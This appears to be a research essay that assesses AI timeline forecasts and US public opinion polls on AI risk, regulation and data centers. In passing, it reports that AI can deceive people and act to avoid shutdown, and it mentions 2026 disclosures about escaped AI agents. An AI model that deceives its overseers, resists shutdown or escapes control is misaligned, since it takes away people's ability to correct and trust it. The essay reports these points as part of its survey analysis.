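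The sequence of jobs seems the most likely of these to matter a lot. Someone who has just estimated that machines will take eighty years to replace surgeons can't consistently say that machines will be able to do all jobs in thirty. A person who reads "every task" may never think of the hardest one. If this explains the difference, the later date comes from more careful thought, though it could still be less accurate than the earlier one.

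Part of the gap may also come from how the dates were calculated. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and said nothing directly about 2116, so that date depends on curves fitted to the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves takes judgment. For a 10% chance, which requires less extrapolation, the two dates were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

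Respondents also said how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This slightly favors the earlier date, but it assumes that progress stays steady and that the last part of the work is no harder than the first.

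Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported allowing "gays" to serve in the military than supported allowing "homosexuals" to. He thinks that people without a clear opinion form one on the spot, and that small differences in wording then influence it. ESPAI's 2023 results support this explanation, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI smarter than people would arrive.

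Estimates of danger may be even more sensitive to wording. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw the odds of other rare events, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues report a gap nearly as large for the risk from AI alone. They say AI researchers might show some of the same effect. But they note that researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, which makes it less likely that 5% is simply the smallest number that came to mind.

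The surveys are better at showing how opinion changes. If the wording stays the same, it should affect answers about equally each time, so the thirteen-year shift in the forecast date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys can reflect a real change in opinion even if few respondents would have defended either date.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and the response figures alone do not rule out a large bias. At least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

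Grace and colleagues say in their defense that they gave people with strong views little reason to come forward. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitation. They tried a $50 reward on a small group, found that it raised the response rate considerably, and then offered it to everyone. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. They also argue that if most respondents saw the future of AI as an ideological issue, far more than 7.6% would have thought about it extensively.

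The 7.6% figure is a good defense against the charge that the survey drew alarmed respondents, but it is also the best evidence that most respondents had no settled belief to report.

Other survey teams have compared respondents with non-respondents. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared demographic data on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents, and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics it measured. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, found that respondents were more likely to work at universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so having fewer of them in the sample could skew the results, but nobody knows in which direction.

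Neither comparison covers opinions, because non-respondents have not given theirs. Müller and Bostrom got three extra replies by pressing non-respondents, and all three put HLMI earlier than the average for their group, which gives no sign that most non-respondents were skeptics. Agreement between separate surveys is somewhat better evidence. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, AI experts gave even odds of HLMI by 2061 and roboticists by 2065, while ESPAI's date at the time was 2061. But people who ignore one survey probably ignore others, so the surveys could share the same bias.

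### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. But the institute hadn't asked panelists how likely rapid progress was. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

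A forecast of the share of a panel that will choose an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 90% chance of something less clear, in which case 15% would. The panelist's expected share for "rapid" is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%, even though they see only a 10% chance of truly rapid progress. Another panelist who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would give the same forecast but see no chance of "rapid" winning the vote.

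One reader raised the problem without success. The blogger titotal then worked through the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute had quickly accepted a simpler criticism, that it had left out the words "best matching". It did not accept a third criticism, that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose one of the three scenarios, and the institute replied that "best matching" allowed for this.

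The institute used this unusual format because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote gives forecasters something definite to predict. The mistake was in the reporting, and it does not affect LEAP's ordinary questions, such as the one about Millennium Prize Problems.

### The early forecasts

Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was real but that later writers exaggerated it. Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon. But in a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider expected a period of partnership between people and computers first, and said it might last 10 years or 500.

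Collections of old forecasts are a poor guide to what the field believed. About 70% of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the first AI scientists, the close-knit futurists of the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People within such circles read and influence one another, so dozens of similar predicted dates may reflect only a few independent opinions.

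Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a similar collection in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third of their 95 dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. AI Impacts later found that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error does not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years. That cluster suggests that people were choosing a time frame that sounded reasonable, but some of it may come from the circles that Muehlhauser identified.

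Michie's 1972 poll is a better sample. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the poll's median of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years in most later surveys. Public statements, which make up most of the early record, also tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. If AGI has more or less arrived, as Greg Brockman believes, the poll's median date of 2022 was only a few years too early. By LEAP's stricter definition, it will probably turn out to be decades too early.

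### Forecasts since 2016

ESPAI's forecasts for particular tasks are easier to score. In 2023, Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 round and found that the experts had predicted six too early and six too late. They were badly wrong about only one, having been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

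Respondents to the 2022 round answered the same questions, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten leading players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

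Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. In both rounds, people put easy-sounding tasks a few years away, medium ones five to ten, and the hardest about fifty. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that transformative AI is always about thirty years away. In the six years between the rounds, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If respondents had always put it the same number of years away, the date would have moved six years. The forecasts for HLMI fit the joke less well, because they fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

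The nine early milestones are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because the same advance in language models accounts for most of them. The good score for 2016 needs revising because it left out milestones that were not yet due. These included theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, which the median respondent expected in 2066, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved in 2026. Scoring distant forecasts early is always biased, because in 2026 it is possible to show that a forecast for 2066 was too late but not that it was too soon.

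People with a record of accurate forecasting also underestimated the models. In mid-2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI models' scores on two tests. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they expected the best model to answer about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly by June 2022 and thought more than 20% extremely unlikely. The best model answered 50% correctly. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, but his forecasts for the following year were close to the results.

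The Forecasting Research Institute scored the near-term forecasts from its persuasion tournament in September 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Both groups had also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. That forecast can't be scored yet, but it looks far too low, given that two AI companies had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

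For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, reported how accurate the predictions were.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
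| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They did well at predicting AI's scores on tests of ability, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world, underestimating revenue by nearly half and expecting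 three times as much public concern as there was. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

In October, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd, a LEAP panelist who was more bullish than most of the panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or economic output by then.

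Todd judged that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code. The site picks the "loudest" public predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd also chose what to score. The two verdicts are compatible if company leaders have been right about the direction of progress but too early with their dates.

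Detailed scenarios have had a similar record. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a very fast path to superintelligence. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, citing Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they are partly assessing their own work. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

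### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 2025 LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in November 2026, met the condition for all three dates.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The experts' 60% forecast scores 0.16, which is better than a 50% forecast, but their 20% and 10% forecasts score 0.64 and 0.81, which is much worse. All three answers are about the same event and should count as one test, though a critic or a defender of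 the panel could each make a case by choosing which answer to quote.

One event cannot show whether the panel is well calibrated, that is, whether its probabilities match how often events happen. Even two dozen unrelated questions would barely distinguish a well-calibrated panel from one whose "60%" events happen 80% of the time. A study of about a million resolved questions, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic errors in some important areas. Forecasts of AGI have no comparable record, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

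A single event can still help distinguish between forecasters. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The first group therefore considered the proof at least five times as likely as the second did. Anyone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put much more weight on the first, at least about mathematics. That confidence should not extend to robots or the job market, where nothing checks answers the way Lean checks proofs.

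In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two such results in three months make bad luck a poor explanation for the 10% forecast, but they are less evidence than two independent events would be, because both came from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability, which nearly everyone had failed to predict. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, since published, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of this kind around 2054, about thirty years away, slightly longer than the 27 years given in 2023.

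### Too soon, then too late

Before 1973 the best-known forecasts were much too early, and the only survey was more cautious. Experts made few forecasts over the next three decades, and most of those were for dates that have not yet arrived. ESPAI's 2016 respondents overestimated AI progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. Since about 2021 most wrong forecasts have been too late, especially in mathematics, cybersecurity and revenue. The main exceptions are the earliest dates given by company leaders and predictions of how much the public would care.

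The early failures are therefore a weak reason to discount forecasts now. Those forecasts came from a few people, such as Simon and Minsky, who were generalizing from their own first programs. ESPAI and LEAP are surveys of hundreds of researchers, most of whom have no program to promote. Recent forecasts also show little field-wide optimism, since the typical expert has expected progress later than it came. Forecasters can still mistake a first success for most of the work, so a forecast based on one impressive result deserves more doubt than one based on a long trend.

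Even if Demis Hassabis's AGI forecast is wrong by the same factor as Simon's chess forecast, AGI would still arrive well before LEAP's median of 2050. Simon gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship, and they took forty. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of four gives eight to twelve years, or roughly 2034 to 2038.

Moving every date earlier to correct for the recent errors would not make the forecasts more reliable. Most of the forecasts that proved too late were about tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also requires machines that can do physical work, such as wiring a house or caring for a patient, and forecasts for physical work have more often been too early.

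## What the public has believed since 1946

Surveys of experts are scarce before 2016, and surveys of the public are scarcer. For the first years of the computer age, the best evidence of what the public believed is newspaper coverage. On February 14, 1946, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania showed the press ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator they had built for the US Army. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers before the reporters looked up. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have taken to land. A Philadelphia paper reported the next day that an "electronic brain" thought faster than Einstein.

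### The electronic brain

In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the ENIAC computer from 1946 and 1947, relying mainly on their headlines. Many called it a brain, a robot, a wizard or a mechanical Einstein. The *New York Post* joked that the machine wouldn't look after the baby yet. Other articles were more sober, and *The New York Times* wrote only that the computer might speed up engineering.

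The people who built and used the machines tried to correct this impression. The War Department told reporters that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, wrote to a high school student that it could do arithmetic but not algebra, and that faster calculators made it more important to train mathematicians. When the London *Times* ran the headline "An Electronic Brain", the physicist D. R. Hartree wrote in to complain. Alan Turing also rejected the idea that a machine could fully replace a human brain, five years before he warned on the radio about machines taking control.

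Martin argues that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. That may be true, but headlines alone cannot establish what readers thought. The clippings may also not be typical of the press, because they come from the papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff, which ended up in the records of a lawsuit. Readers already knew the idea of a thinking machine from films such as *Metropolis*, so journalists did not have to invent it.

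### A useful tool and a thinking machine

R. S. Lee conducted the earliest survey that Martin cites, in the United States in 1963. Lee found that people saw computers in two ways, as useful instruments that helped people and as awesome machines that thought for themselves. How strongly someone held one view was almost unrelated to how strongly they held the other, which a single question about whether computers were good or bad would not have shown. The same person could be glad that a computer handled the payroll and still find it "strange and frightening".

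To measure the second attitude, Lee asked whether people agreed that computers can think as a human being does, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people. According to Martin, surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 also found a significant number of people who thought this way. Martin gives no percentages and treats the belief as a leftover from the 1946 publicity. Some of the belief looks more reasonable now than in 1995. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements read to them, which probably made the belief seem more common than it was.

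Australians surveyed in 1981, in results published in 1983, worried that computers would take jobs and make life less human, and were uneasy about how much control computers might have over their lives. They were probably thinking more of government records and automated decisions than of a machine takeover. Americans told pollsters about similar worries in 2026, but also mentioned data centers.

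### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used newspaper articles to try to fill the gap between these surveys. They collected more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published from 1986 to 2016 and kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed.

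Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of an AI winter.

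The finding about loss of control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. In a year with fifty articles about AI, a rise from two mentions to six would triple the share. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed all the errors but 41% of the correct labels too. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Those mistakes would create a rising trend only if the workers made more of them about recent articles.

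One of their examples also shows how hard it is to infer public belief from newspaper coverage. It comes from a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The article was evidently about the AAAI panel that Horvitz himself had chaired, which was skeptical of such a danger. An article can therefore count as a sign of growing fear even when the experts in it are trying to reassure people.

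Fast and Horvitz acknowledge that a newspaper is only a proxy for the public. As a check, they trained a program on the labeled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts, where fear of losing control of AI rose similarly between 2010 and 2015. This is modest support, because Reddit's users are not typical of the public either and often discuss what they have just read in the news. There is little direct evidence of public opinion from the time, but Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 poll for the British Science Association in which one in three people believed that the rise of AI threatened humanity.

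### Sooner than the experts, then later

When pollsters began asking the public for dates, people gave earlier ones than experts had. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Combined by ESPAI's method, the answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, 35 years earlier than the forecast from the researchers ESPAI surveyed. In an earlier survey by Toby Walsh, readers of a news article about AI gave a median date of 2039, 22 years before the experts' date.

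By 2026 the order seemed to have reversed, with the public expecting slower progress than experts. That spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public also expected AI to have less effect on society by 2040 than the experts did. Its average rating on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25, about 0.8 below the experts', and had barely changed in nine months.

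Differences in wording account for some of this. Zhang and Dafoe defined HLMI as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, which is less demanding than ESPAI's definition. They doubted that this explained the gap, because they had seen similar results in a 2017 pilot survey that, they say, used ESPAI's definition. But the pilot question they reproduce asked about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is also much less demanding than ESPAI's definition, so the pilot doesn't rule out wording as an explanation.

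The format of the question may matter as much. Someone who has no idea whether HLMI will exist in ten years may well answer "about 50%". If enough people do this, the public's date for even odds will be about ten years away, regardless of what people believe. The median of 54% is close enough to 50% to suggest that this may have happened. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median of exactly 50% for the same year.

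The samples also differed. Zhang and Dafoe questioned their respondents once, whereas LEAP's public participants had agreed to answer repeated surveys about AI and may think harder about it than most people. Experts have also moved their forecasts earlier since 2016, so the gap would have narrowed even if the public had not changed its mind.

The best reason to doubt a complete reversal is a poll from the fall of 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. LEAP's experts put AGI, a lesser achievement, at 2050, if it comes at all this century. The public still seems to expect general superhuman AI sooner than experts do, but it expects slower progress than they do on eight-hour programming tasks, which few people outside the industry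 have any reason to think about.

The public's lower estimate of AI's effect on society came from a broad question and is harder to explain away. Many people may expect very capable machines soon but doubt that they will change ordinary life as much as electricity did. The public is also less hopeful than the experts. In the same round of LEAP, 42% of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

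### Two sponsors and the question of a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the 2025 poll, says it works to steer technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". It published the results on October 19, the same month as its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The poll's main finding was that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

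Bryson Gillette, the polling firm, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that 30% chose "never", so about a third must have chosen to wait for proof of safety. Before answering, the 2,000 respondents read a text, reproduced in the report, that defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers believe such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and finally that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks".

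This briefing is fairly balanced, and it lets people answer a question they may never have considered. But few voters get such a briefing, so the 64% is better evidence of what people conclude after a short introduction than of what they already thought. The remark about months or weeks may also have led respondents to give earlier dates. The institute says the public sees superhuman AI as "slightly farther off" than expert-level AI, while its pollster, Bryson Gillette, says people expect it to take "much longer".

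Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI worry about it more. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But some quiz points were for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who follow warnings about AI would know this, so the quiz partly measured whether respondents had heard the case for worrying. Other measures of familiarity showed the opposite pattern. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%, and among those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, at 46%.

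*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a result that sounds quite different. In its survey, 66% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, and 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. The institute has pressed for regulation of advanced AI since its founding in 2023, and says it aims to inform policymakers, the media and the public. Its result suits a group that wants rules Congress might pass, much as the 64% suits a group that wants a prohibition.

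The two polls conflict less than their headlines do. The ban that voters rejected in June 2026 would have covered every system more powerful than those already in use, not just superhuman ones, and would have lasted until research proved such systems safe. When the AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about AI smarter than people, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can show they can control it. That is close to the Future of Life Institute's position, though people's general tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflated the 82%.

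Poll results also depend on which alternatives people are offered. The Future of Life Institute let people support several approaches at once, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, a ban lost heavily to standards but beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Its questions about data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI, show the effect more clearly. With the same description of the ban, 57% wanted to keep data centers out of their area when the alternative was data centers with no rules specific to AI, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and job protections.

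Someone could therefore use the same poll to show that Americans favor a ban or that they oppose one. A question with more options gives a better idea of where people stand. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University offered four choices about the pace of development. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette study from the next month, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

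The AI Policy Institute's sample is a further weakness. The institute recruited 1,007 people from online panels that anyone can join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. Weighting can correct for age or education but not for whatever makes people sign up for surveys. The institute points out that in 2023 the polling company YouGov asked some of the same questions and got similar answers. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the agreement is only limited reassurance.

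### The trend since 2023

Polls by organizations with no position on AI regulation are the best guide to how public opinion has changed, because they have repeated several questions over the past three years.

In April 2023, soon after the letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined share fell to 43% by November, according to YouGov, and to 36% by December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was back at 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) described a similar dip and recovery in the share of people who think AI does more harm than good.

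| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | Not given here | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Not given here | Not given here | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

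Much of the recent increase in concern is therefore a return to 2023 levels. AI became far more capable between 2023 and the end of 2024, yet fewer people feared that it would end humanity. Public concern seems to have followed publicity and personal experience more than advances in the technology. Quinnipiac's figures are higher than Gallup's partly because Gallup also offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026.

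Young adults' views have changed most. In Gallup's polls, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. They have also used AI tools most readily, so unfamiliarity can't explain the change. A likelier reason is that they are looking for their first jobs. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

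Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. One plausible reason is that a Republican president was promoting AI, though neither poll tested this.

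The parties are much closer on what to do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of one party and 83% of the other agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC survey conducted in late September with 2,140 people from a randomly recruited panel, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said that neither could be trusted.

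Trends can also differ within a single survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 93% of the first group took part again. The share who expected AI to harm the country over ten years fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance, but the share who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

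### What people mean when they say they are worried

Results from polls that mention the end of humanity vary widely with the wording of the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) based its headline on a September poll for *Politico* in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity. "Could" includes a chance of one in a thousand, so a person can agree with that statement, and even say they are concerned, while thinking that outcome very unlikely.

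The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely. Only 27% said yes. An October poll by Reuters and the research company Ipsos found that 62% of voters worried that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

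| Poll | What the question was about | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% (38% very concerned) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% (16% very concerned) |
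| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The two highest figures come from polls taken after the resignations and the disclosures about escaped AI agents in the summer and early fall of 2026. Worry probably rose then, but no pollster in the table asked the same question before and after those events, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the news from that of the wording.

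A less leading method is to ask people to name the dangers themselves. In one British survey, interviewers asked people to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and similar weapons with 42% and pandemics with 37%. YouGov found a similar pattern in the United States in 2023, when it offered a list of possible causes and at least four of them concerned more people than AI did.

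When pollsters ask about extinction and other harms together, more people are usually concerned about the other harms. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 83% were concerned about technology's effect on privacy and 84% about misinformation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% feared a loss of control. Fewer saw foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to American workers than AI. When Quinnipiac asked people in September 2026 which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

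AP-NORC's poll is the main exception. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But "human control" could mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over, or it could mean having a doctor check an AI's diagnosis. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 81% of Americans said they would want a person and an AI to read their medical scans together, even if the AI alone had proved more accurate than a person.

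Some surveys leave out superintelligence. Annenberg asked people how AI would affect 13 areas of life. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% benefit, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm. The list did not include loss of control, so the survey can't show how it would have ranked.

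Opposition to data centers has even less to do with superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community. Offered three possible reasons, 72% of the opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Fear of superintelligence might well be another reason, but the pollsters did not offer it as a choice. By November, opposition in another poll had reached 72%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

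The polls suggest that most of the public's hostility to AI is about jobs, privacy, children and electricity bills. Fear of superintelligence is widespread but secondary. When they have to choose, a third of Americans consider autonomous AI a greater danger than human misuse, but few people bring up AI unprompted when they think about extinction. There is also little sign that most people see today's AI as a step toward something that will outdo them at everything. Gallup's respondents still rated AI worse than people at most of the tasks in the survey, including driving and giving medical advice, though fewer did so than in 2023.

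Opinions that people hold only when asked about them seldom decide how they vote. In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 25% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two, only about 2% thought extinction was likely and did. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter struggling to pay rent can care about extinction and still rank it third. Some may also think voting can't affect it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

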